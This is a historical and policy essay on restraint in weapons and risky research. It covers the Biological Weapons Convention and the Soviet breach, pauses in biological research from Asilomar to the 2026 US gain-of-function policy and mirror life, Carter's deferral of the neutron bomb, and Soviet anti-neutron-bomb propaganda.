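Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on negotiating about chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this condition in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

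Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. Whether a flask of bacteria is legal therefore depends largely on what its owner intends to do with it. The treaty does not forbid research. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

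Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with Raymond Zilinskas, criticised the final text in testimony to Congress. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. His claim about verification seems too strong, because the British draft allowed the United Nations to investigate when a country complained of a biological attack but did not provide for routine inspection of laboratories.

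The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory, as the test-ban talks had shown. Western officials also doubted how much inspectors could find, since staff could clean a plant and switch it to making vaccines before a visit. The United States had already decided it did not need biological weapons, so it had less reason to insist on a way to catch countries that kept them.

### The Soviet breach

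At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the Defence Ministry, but many operated under civilian cover, including those of a new organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime production, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

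The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory.

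In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. By then the treaty it violated had been in force for more than fourteen years, while the reserve plants needed at most a year to start production. Anyone relying on the treaty would therefore probably not have responded to a Soviet decision to prepare for biological war until it was too late.

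American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about its biological weapons programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found Politburo documents proving that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying its existence to them. The two governments kept the matter largely private because they were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and nuclear arms and did not want to weaken him. Iklé had predicted thirty years earlier that governments injured by a violation would put other policies first.

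President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to British and American visitors, but its negotiators let the talks on access drag on until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Western aid programmes gained access to many of the sites that had operated under civilian cover and found legitimate work there.

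American intelligence had meanwhile made the renunciation harder to believe, although it was real. Starting in 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Moscow false information about American weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax programme. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the larger decision to violate the treaty, because the former Soviet officials he interviewed gave him no reason to think so and there is no mention of it in the Central Committee papers.

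### The verification protocol of 2001

Starting in 1995, negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigators in when another member made a serious accusation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose defence and company secrets.

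The first objection was reasonable, because a country that hid 40 facilities from spies for years might well have prepared some of them for scheduled visits. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least force a cheating country to keep a consistent false story at every site, which takes a lot of work and gives defectors and analysts more to contradict.

Later that summer The New York Times revealed some of the secrets. For defensive purposes, American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether others could do the same unnoticed. Officials considered both projects legal, but some arms control specialists thought the bomb breached the treaty. Nixon's order had left open this kind of work on "offensive aspects", and American officials would have objected to finding it in a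 Russian laboratory.

### Whether the renunciation was a mistake

The Soviet programme gives critics of unverified restraint a strong case. The United States disarmed, signed a treaty and largely stopped worrying, while the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty may have made matters worse by giving Western governments a reason to assume the problem had gone away. Nixon's confidence in his intelligence agencies was also misplaced, because they had suspicions for years but no proof until the head of one of the Soviet laboratories defected.

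But keeping the American weapons would probably have achieved little. The Soviet programme began in 1928, before the United States had one, and continued through every change in relations between the two countries. Leitenberg notes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed elements already visible in the American programme before 1969, partly because the Pentagon had carelessly published details of its weapons. A continuing American programme might have given Soviet scientists more ideas to copy.

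The breach also harmed the United States less than the size of the Soviet programme suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a missile warhead for germs, and its aircraft could not deliver them to the continental United States apart from Alaska. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Nuclear retaliation remained available throughout. US allies bore more of the risk and could have complained that Washington's relaxed approach to verification endangered them.

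On balance, Nixon's decision still looks sound because it never relied on Soviet compliance. The treaty is less reliable as evidence that other countries had disarmed. A government that would be in serious danger if its rival cheated cannot follow Nixon's example with the same confidence.

### Pauses by scientists and funders

Biologists have paused experiments mainly because they feared causing accidents or giving ideas to people who might misuse them. Laboratories compete for publications and grants, so each one that stops has some reason to worry about those that do not. The five main pauses differed in what would end them and in what followed.

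| Pause | In force | What it covered | What would end it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Certain experiments joining genes from different organisms | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | US guidelines, June 1976 |
| H5N1 bird flu | January 2012 to January 2013 | Research on how the virus might spread between mammals | At first 60 days, later national rules | A US funding review, with no common international rule |
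| US gain-of-function funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | New federal money for making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A study of risks and benefits, and a new policy | A review procedure |
| US suspension | May 2025, still in force in early October 2026 | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research | A new policy, then the bodies to carry it out | A funding ban, with review of borderline work |
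| Mirror life | December 2024, open-ended | Creating organisms made of mirror-image molecules | Compelling evidence of safety | Nothing binding until a US funding ban in July 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

By 1974 biologists had learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that might make bacteria more harmful and experiments that used genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

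About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but they continued to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments. One new precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months later and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

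Asilomar succeeded largely because the condition for ending the pause was modest. Biologists had a technical problem they could work on during the pause, and the people who had to stop were mostly the people who would decide when to restart. Critics have since complained that this arrangement was too comfortable, because it limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left the public out. The organisers also kept biological warfare off the agenda. Leitenberg describes how Soviet scientists were starting to apply molecular genetics to weapons in the same years.

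### Bird flu and the funding pause of 2014

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work to give governments time to discuss it.

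The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said that scientists should keep waiting if they worked in, or were funded by, countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, including the United States. The United States soon introduced a special review for funding such projects. During the pause, the advisory board changed its mind and the journals published both papers, so the pause delayed new experiments but did not stop the existing results from spreading.

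The next pause came from the government. In mid-2014 American federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause first halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them, some because they seemed important for public health.

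Officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and in December 2017 they lifted the pause and introduced a review procedure. A funding agency would refer a proposal to a departmental committee if it expected the work to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years. This may be because few such projects existed, but the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether the committee would see it.

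### The suspension of 2025 and the policy of 2026

The Biden administration wrote a broader replacement in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It required officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The order defined such research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or helping it to escape vaccines.

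The 120 days ran out in early September. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported that no policy had appeared and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology. NIH did suspend dozens of pathogen studies over the summer, but scientists complained that they could not tell what the definition covered. The suspension was supposed to last about four months, but with no policy and no other end date, it continued.

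The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. For the most dangerous experiments, the deferral has become a ban on federal funding, though officials must review the policy at least every four years.

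As of early October 2026, the suspension remains in force, and it will stay so until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review system. The policy calls for the review body by 18 October 2026, guidance to laboratories by 17 November and local review committees by mid-January 2027. Given what happened with the first deadline, researchers would be unwise to plan around these dates.

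Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such research, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and noted that it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

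In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of using subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. Its own policy still requires researchers to judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and whether the consequences for society could be significant. In *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), RAND researchers urged agencies to adopt objective criteria instead.

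### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that one was probably at least a decade away and that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards such cells themselves, asked funders not to support attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

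This pause comes much earlier in the research than the others. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their viruses when they stopped, whereas any mirror-life programme would still need years of difficult work, much of which other biologists would probably notice. Almost nobody has yet built a career or a company around the final product. The scientists also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, so the pause can continue indefinitely without renewal.

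The call has since gained support. Biologists discussed it at Asilomar in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, and UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a worldwide moratorium. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 then listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund.

Biologists disagree about how far research toward a mirror cell should go. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug development much easier, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping such research. The American policy probably does not settle the question, because it excludes experiments in which a dangerous outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely, and no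 single experiment on a ribosome is likely to produce an organism.

### Who could tell whether laboratories complied

Nobody inspected laboratories during the 1974 moratorium, but Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed it, and no clear breach has come to light. The field was small, and its members knew what their competitors were doing. More importantly, a biologist who broke the moratorium would normally have done so to publish first, and publishing would have revealed the breach. The same was true of the flu researchers in 2012, but not of Biopreparat's scientists, who gained nothing by publishing.

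The guidelines that followed Asilomar gave NIH more information about compliance. According to NIH (2026), institutions it supports must follow them as a condition of their funding, register a biosafety committee, and report significant problems or violations within 30 days. NIH still relies on institutions to report their own problems and violations. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified for that use. They destroyed the results, and outsiders learned of the experiment months later from a journalist. In *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, whether or not they are genetically modified.

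Reporting by laboratories worked badly in a case that began during the 2014 funding pause. NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that was funding work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, whether its plans fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and NIH agreed on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. NIH therefore depended on a grantee in New York to tell it what a laboratory in China had found. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

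The 2026 policy relies on written statements backed by penalties. Researchers must state whether a project could count as dangerous, their institution must certify the answer, and anyone who unexpectedly produces a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a false statement. Each year, the new review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project is harmless. Even if it audited the full 25 per cent and caught every false statement among them, the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain from lying for audits alone to meet the deterrence condition. Losing grants for five years would probably be a large enough penalty for a university, because its many other projects would lose funding too.

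The policy puts much less pressure on laboratories without federal money. It only encourages them to adopt similar rules, with a warning that they may otherwise find it harder to win federal funds later. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. American funders have even less influence over a foreign laboratory that has never applied to them for money.

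## The neutron bomb: how production was deferred and then resumed, 1977–1992

President Carter spent months trying to make European allies share the decision on whether to build the neutron bomb, then deferred production just as they were about to agree. The warheads would be American, so he could have decided alone, as American officials could when stopping funding for risky biology experiments.

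### A warhead for killing tank crews

The neutron bomb, which officials called an enhanced radiation warhead, was a small hydrogen bomb designed to let as many neutrons as possible escape from the fusion reaction. The physicist Samuel Cohen conceived it in 1958. Its neutrons pass through tank armour and kill the crew. In *The Neutron Warhead* (1978), the US Army officer Vardamis repeated a common estimate that about 80 per cent of the weapon's energy came out as radiation, compared with 5 per cent for an atomic (fission) weapon. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high. Neutrons carry about that share of the fusion energy, but the fission trigger also releases energy, mostly as blast and heat.

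Even so, a neutron warhead would damage a much smaller area than a fission weapon delivering the same radiation dose. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) reprinted Cohen's figures for an explosion about 460 metres above the ground. A one-kiloton neutron warhead would deliver 8,000 rads, which disables people within minutes and kills them in a day or two, out to about 760 metres. A fission weapon would need ten kilotons to do the same. Its blast would badly damage houses out to about 2,100 metres, compared with 460 metres for the neutron warhead, so the damaged area would be more than 20 times as large.

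The Army wanted the warhead for the Lance, a mobile missile with a range of about 120 kilometres, and for shells fired by its 8-inch guns. By one count from 1978, the Soviet Union and its allies had 20,500 main battle tanks in Central Europe and NATO had 7,000. NATO planned to make up the difference with nuclear weapons, but most of them would explode on West German soil. War games predicted five million civilian casualties there, according to Biddle's *Neutron Bomb*. Supporters of the new warhead argued that Soviet leaders might not believe NATO would do this to a country it was defending, and would find a threat to use a less destructive weapon more believable.

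Opponents replied that a president would also be more tempted to use the neutron bomb, and that any nuclear battle could escalate into a general nuclear war. Supporters answered that only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that he would know he was starting a nuclear war whichever warhead he chose. Vardamis found this convincing for Carter but worried about a later president, whose generals might press harder for a weapon that seemed clean.

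The neutron bomb also raised military doubts. Tank crews farther from the explosion might receive a fatal dose and still fight on for a while. Army planners spoke of firing 30 to 50 nuclear weapons in one package, only some of them neutron warheads, and Soviet commanders had shown little interest in sparing German towns. Neutron warheads were therefore much more certain to reduce the damage from a single explosion than from a whole battle.

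### A line in the energy budget

On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus reported in The Washington Post that the budget of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which made nuclear warheads, contained money for the neutron bomb. President Gerald Ford had approved the request the previous November, and American officials had told NATO about the plan in 1976 and met no objections. Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew nothing about it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, later said that without the articles the Army would have deployed the warheads and nobody would have noticed.

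Opponents in the Senate tried to stop the programme. After a closed session, senators voted 43 to 42 to let the president decide whether to go ahead. On 12 July Carter said he had not decided but wanted to keep the option, and he asked Congress for the money.

Carter signed the funding act in August. It gave him the money for production without requiring him to spend it. Before production could start, he had to certify that it was in the national interest, and Congress then had 45 days in which both houses could vote to block it (Viola 2015, *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*).

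### Who would decide first

The warheads were of little use unless a European country accepted them, and West Germany was the obvious candidate. In July 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Carter that the Europeans would accept the weapon under pressure but would "breathe easier if you should cancel". *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) follows the negotiations through American, Dutch and German records.

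Carter wanted the allies to agree to deployment before he decided on production. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted the United States to decide on production first, then NATO to decide on deployment, and the countries involved to be named only after that. He also insisted that West Germany not be the only country involved.

Both men had good reason to wait. If Carter produced the warheads and the allies refused them, he would have an unpopular weapon and nowhere to deploy it. If Schmidt agreed first and Carter then changed his mind, Schmidt would have fought his own party for nothing. Neither could hold the other to a commitment, and public protest made going first riskier.

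Carter was also changing a decades-old arrangement in which American presidents decided on nuclear weapons for Europe and allied leaders told their critics that they were following Washington's advice. Richard Burt, who covered the affair for The New York Times, said in *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television discussion on 10 April 1978, that Carter had not told the Europeans he was changing the rules.

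### What to ask of the Soviet Union

Schmidt wanted NATO to offer the Soviet Union a trade before deploying any warheads. He preferred to link the warheads to slow-moving talks on conventional forces in Europe, where tanks were a main concern. Harold Brown favoured a trade for the SS-20, a new Soviet missile with several warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 16 November 1977 Carter's senior advisers agreed that the United States should produce the warheads if West Germany would accept them, and that it should discuss both trades with its allies. On the record of the meeting, Carter wrote "OK-with ER tied to SS20".

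Each trade had a drawback. A Soviet cut in tanks would have reduced the need for the warhead, but General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that NATO would then be left with its old nuclear weapons. The SS-20 trade would have left the Soviet tanks in place. It also required Moscow to give up a missile that threatened every West European capital in return for the United States forgoing a short-range weapon that did not yet exist. Stanley Resor, the American negotiator in the force talks, expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and the Soviet news agency TASS did say that the two weapons were unrelated.

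By March 1978 officials had planned for the United States to announce production of the warheads and for NATO to offer not to deploy them if the Soviet Union made a suitable concession. Otherwise, deployment would follow. The first weapons would take an estimated 18 to 30 months to reach the field, so the allies could negotiate during production. Joseph Luns, NATO's secretary general, would announce the agreement, and governments that disliked it could stay silent. The option to stay silent mattered most for the Netherlands, where the defence minister had just resigned over the weapon and parliament had passed a non-binding resolution against it.

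James Goodby, a State Department official who worked on the plan, recalled in an interview published by the oral history association ADST that NATO never settled what concession to ask the Soviet Union for. But the plan would have deferred deployment on much clearer terms than Carter later set for deferring production, because the Soviet Union would have known that the weapon was coming and that a concession could stop it.

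### Carter cancels the meeting

NATO's council was to meet on Monday 20 March to begin approving the plan. Carter's advisers sent him a memorandum about it the Friday before, as he was leaving for a weekend in Georgia. According to Goodby, Carter had not understood until then that the process was about to commit him to production. He cancelled the meeting and rebuked Vance, Brown and Brzezinski for putting him in that position.

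Over the next two weeks Carter leaned towards cancelling the weapon altogether. Brzezinski argued that this would look like giving in to Moscow. In early April Burt reported that Carter had decided against production, which angered the weapon's supporters in Congress. Schmidt sent an urgent cable, and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, flew to Washington. Carter's advisers then persuaded him to defer production and keep the option. He wrote in his diary that he wanted to drop the idea without appearing weak.

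### The terms of 7 April

Carter opened his four-paragraph statement of 7 April 1978 by deferring "production". This was the earliest stage he could still defer, because American scientists had tested neutron warheads in the early 1960s. He then described the decision still to be made as one about the "incorporation" of radiation features into weapons that the Army would modernise in any case.

Carter said the decision would be "influenced" by Soviet "restraint" in all conventional and nuclear programmes and deployments that affected the security of the United States or Western Europe, which included tanks, SS-20 missiles and much else. He did not specify how much restraint would satisfy him or when he would judge it. Because Soviet restraint would only influence the decision, he could still build the weapon after a Soviet concession or leave it unbuilt without one.

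Senator Sam Nunn, who had led the weapon's supporters, called the result "an invisible bargaining chip" in the television discussion three days later. Seymour Weiss, a former State Department official, thought the Soviet Union would bargain only if it was sure the United States was going ahead. Representative Ted Weiss, who opposed the weapon, hoped American restraint would prompt some Soviet restraint.

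Events mostly supported Nunn's view. By early 1981 the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s at about one a week, and it gave them up only under a 1987 treaty that also removed new American missiles from Europe. But the Soviet leadership had changed by then, so the American missiles may not have been the only reason it agreed. The deferral was also not a fair test of Ted Weiss's idea, because Soviet leaders could not have known how much restraint Carter wanted or what they would get in return.

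Carter also had a condition that he left out of the statement. On 2 August 1978 he wrote to Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapons if the Europeans would commit to accepting them. In May the Heritage Foundation had already described such a commitment as a condition, so informed people in Washington evidently understood this. The deferral could therefore end if officials in Bonn or Brussels changed their minds, however well the Soviet Union behaved.

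### Making the parts

Viola found that Carter soon went beyond modernising the old warheads and in 1978 ordered production of all the critical components of the neutron warheads, stopping just short of assembly. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, that the United States was "still building" the weapon, including the containers for its tritium. Ronald Reagan said in August 1981 that the previous administration had authorised manufacture and kept the components in separate places.

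Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a different account, in which the Army could convert new Lance and 8-inch warheads by inserting a special component that nobody would build without a separate decision. That may have been the original arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with what Carter told Strauss and what Reagan said he had inherited, both of which fit Viola's account.

By 1980, the United States was deferring little more than assembly and deployment. Measured by the five questions, the deferral had become very weak. Continued work had removed most of the delay in reversing it, and Carter had never clearly said what would end it. The Soviet Union could not verify it either, because a photograph of an American weapons plant would not show whether workers were fitting one component into another, and no agreement gave Soviet inspectors the right to look inside.

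The Americans knew just as little about Soviet warheads. At the meeting of November 1977, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger had suggested that the Soviet Union might already have built neutron weapons. After Carter's announcement, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said his country would not produce them and invited Carter to join a ban. Carter dismissed the offer because the Soviet Union faced no large tank armies and had little use for such a weapon. He could also have objected that neither side could verify a ban.

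Breaking the deferral would have done the United States very little harm, since Carter had promised the Soviet Union nothing definite. The Cato Institute reports that the Soviet government had threatened to build neutron bombs if the Americans deployed them, but by Carter's own reasoning that threat was weak. Congress was a more serious obstacle, because the 1977 act let it block production.

### Why Carter deferred

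Many people at the time thought Carter had moral objections. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and Burt believed he had disliked the neutron bomb from the start. William Woessner, a State Department official who dealt with Germany, passed on a story that Carter had prayed one night and woken up convinced the weapon was immoral. Woessner did not claim to know this at first hand, and he said nobody had ever explained the reversal to his satisfaction. But Carter said publicly in July 1977 that the weapon was no more wicked than other nuclear weapons, and he would hardly have ordered its parts if he had found it uniquely immoral.

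Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, blamed the allies. He recalled that Carter asked Genscher whether West Germany would deploy the weapon, and that Genscher said it would only if the Dutch did, which they would not. Carter then kept to his decision and let Schmidt blame him in public. But this conversation came after Carter had cancelled the NATO meeting, so it can explain only why he did not change his mind again. Hunter's memory may not be exact, because van Dijk notes that in another interview he named Belgium instead of the Netherlands.

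Schmidt maintained that he had kept his side of the bargain. *Support for Carter* (1978), a Reuters report from Bonn printed in The Press, quotes him telling parliament that West Germany had informed Washington six months earlier that it would accept the weapons. He still defended the deferral as a signal to the Soviet bloc. George Vest, another State Department official, later heard from a White House aide that Brzezinski had told Carter the Germans were about to back out. Vest thought this was wrong, because they had already accepted the whole plan. If the aide's story is true, Carter may have acted on bad information. Brzezinski accepted some blame for not keeping Carter well enough informed about the talks.

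Carter's critics called him indecisive, but Viola argues that he was ambivalent because he had several firm aims that conflicted. He wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, make the allies take more responsibility for NATO's arms, and avoid looking weak to Moscow. He also came to doubt that the warhead would deter an attack, because he feared that using it would lead to a wider nuclear war. He eventually decided that the political damage outweighed the military benefit.

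This explains more of the evidence than the other accounts do, including the production of parts, which makes sense if Carter wanted to keep an option he did not much like. But Viola is too quick to dismiss the allies' reluctance. By his own account, Carter was willing throughout the affair to produce the weapon if two continental European countries agreed beforehand to take it. The simplest reading is that Carter thought the weapon was worth having only if others shared the blame for it, and that the vague support in the March plan did not persuade him that they would.

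### Reagan's decision

Reagan ended the deferral in August 1981. He ordered the warheads assembled and stored in the United States, without asking the allies to commit themselves. Schmidt and Luns endorsed this. They were trying to win public acceptance for new American missiles in Europe and did not want a second argument about neutron weapons. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had also made the decision easier to defend. Reagan did not have to show that the Soviet Union had failed Carter's test, because Carter had never defined it.

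Reagan had settled the dispute over who should go first by separating production from deployment. This made the warheads less useful militarily, because they were meant to stop a sudden tank attack, and in a crisis the Army would first have had to fly them across the Atlantic and find an ally willing to receive them.

France, which kept its nuclear forces outside NATO's command, disclosed in 1978 that it was also considering a neutron bomb. It began production in 1982 under President François Mitterrand and cancelled the programme in 1986, after Jacques Chirac became prime minister. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, by numerous accounts, China has tested and possesses neutron weapons. It also cites a 2000 CIA report on Soviet tests in the early 1980s that simulated the effects of the American weapon. Russia later drew on those tests for a very small warhead, because it had lost its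 advantage in conventional forces and had to consider fighting on its own territory.

The American weapons lost their purpose when the Soviet threat to Western Europe receded. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the military to eliminate all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including the Lance warheads and the artillery shells. The Army withdrew them in 1992, and workers at the Pantex plant in Texas dismantled the last shell in 2003.

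## Protest and Soviet propaganda as causes of Western restraint, 1977–1987

The Soviet Union campaigned against the neutron bomb for most of the ten months before Carter deferred it. Soviet propagandists spread the main objections, but American reporters and West German politicians had raised them. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim, later made by some American officials, that the Soviet campaign caused the deferral. A few years later, much larger protests failed to keep new American missiles out of Europe, though they probably helped persuade the US government to negotiate.

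### How American newspapers described the weapon

Pincus's first article in The Washington Post, headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget", described the first American battlefield nuclear weapon designed specifically to kill people with neutrons. Two days later, Vardamis records, the newspaper's editors compared the weapon to chemical and biological weapons. In July The Christian Science Monitor called it morally abhorrent, and The New York Times called it "a virtual death ray".

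The Post also wrote repeatedly about secrecy, claiming in one headline that the Pentagon had wanted to hide production. This gave members of Congress a second reason to object, and Senator Mark Hatfield complained that they had learned about the weapon "more by discovery than by information".

A neutron warhead would still wreck houses near the explosion, but many people came to think of it as a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. Vardamis thought officials had made this misunderstanding worse by calling it an "enhanced radiation weapon", when "reduced blast" warhead would have been just as accurate.

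On 21 July 1977 a young man at a public meeting in Yazoo City, Mississippi, asked Carter why he was encouraging a weapon that seemed to put property before human life. Carter answered that an M-16 rifle also kills people and spares buildings. Ferran's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* says the question repeated a Soviet talking point almost word for word. But Ferran also found that an American reporter had made the same point to President Kennedy in August 1961. The young man had probably got the idea from American newspapers, which had been describing the weapon this way for six weeks.

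This description may have influenced Carter. *Press and the Neutron Bomb* (Whitman, 1983), a Harvard teaching case, mentions later reports that he deferred the weapon partly because he did not want to embrace a bomb with that reputation. If those reports are right, American journalists contributed substantially to the deferral.

### The Soviet campaign

Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the weapon on 19 June 1977, citing press reports. A month later, organisations that Moscow controlled began issuing protests. The most important was the Helsinki-based World Peace Council, which got nearly all its money from the Soviet Union. It announced a week of action for 6–13 August, starting on the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Demonstrators gathered outside American consulates and embassies in Turkey and West Germany, and a group in Peru wrote to the United Nations.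 Twenty-eight communist parties signed an appeal, but the Yugoslav and Romanian parties apparently refused.

State Department analysts reconstructed the campaign four years later, in a report now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1981). They found that Soviet leaders took months to produce a disarmament proposal to go with it. In November Brezhnev suggested that all countries stop producing nuclear weapons, though the analysts thought even he did not expect much support. In December he hinted that the Soviet Union might build its own neutron bomb and proposed that both sides renounce the weapon. This suited him because some West German socialists were thinking of trading the neutron bomb for cuts in Soviet tanks, and a mutual renunciation would not have required those cuts.

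In January 1978 Brezhnev wrote to the heads of Western governments, warning that the neutron bomb would seriously threaten détente, the easing of tension between East and West. Soviet parliamentarians and trade unionists wrote to their Western counterparts. Soviet commentators claimed that the weapon endangered the talks on strategic arms. The State Department analysts called this claim "puffery", because the Soviet position in those talks never changed materially.

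### The Dutch petition

The largest European protest took place in the Netherlands. On 20 August 1977, 130 people launched an appeal against the weapon in the Dutch Communist Party's newspaper, at the party's initiative. The Inter-Church Peace Council, which Dutch churches had set up, helped the appeal reach beyond the newspaper's readers. By March 1978 the organisers had collected more than a million signatures in a country of 14 million people. On 19 March about 40,000 people marched through Amsterdam during an international forum that Dutch communists had organised with Soviet help.

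A hostile Heritage Foundation paper, *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), attributes all this to the Dutch Communist Party, acting in the service of Soviet propaganda. The party did start the petition. But it had won only about 140,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of the total, in the May 1977 election, so at least six out of seven people who signed cannot have voted for it. The paper explains the wider support by saying that the churchgoers and pacifists who joined did not know who was behind the campaign. Some probably did not, but they might still have opposed the weapon if they had known.

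The petition made it riskier for Dutch ministers to accept the warheads, and West Germany did not want to be the only host. This seems the most plausible way that European protest affected Carter's decision.

### The CIA's study of September 1977

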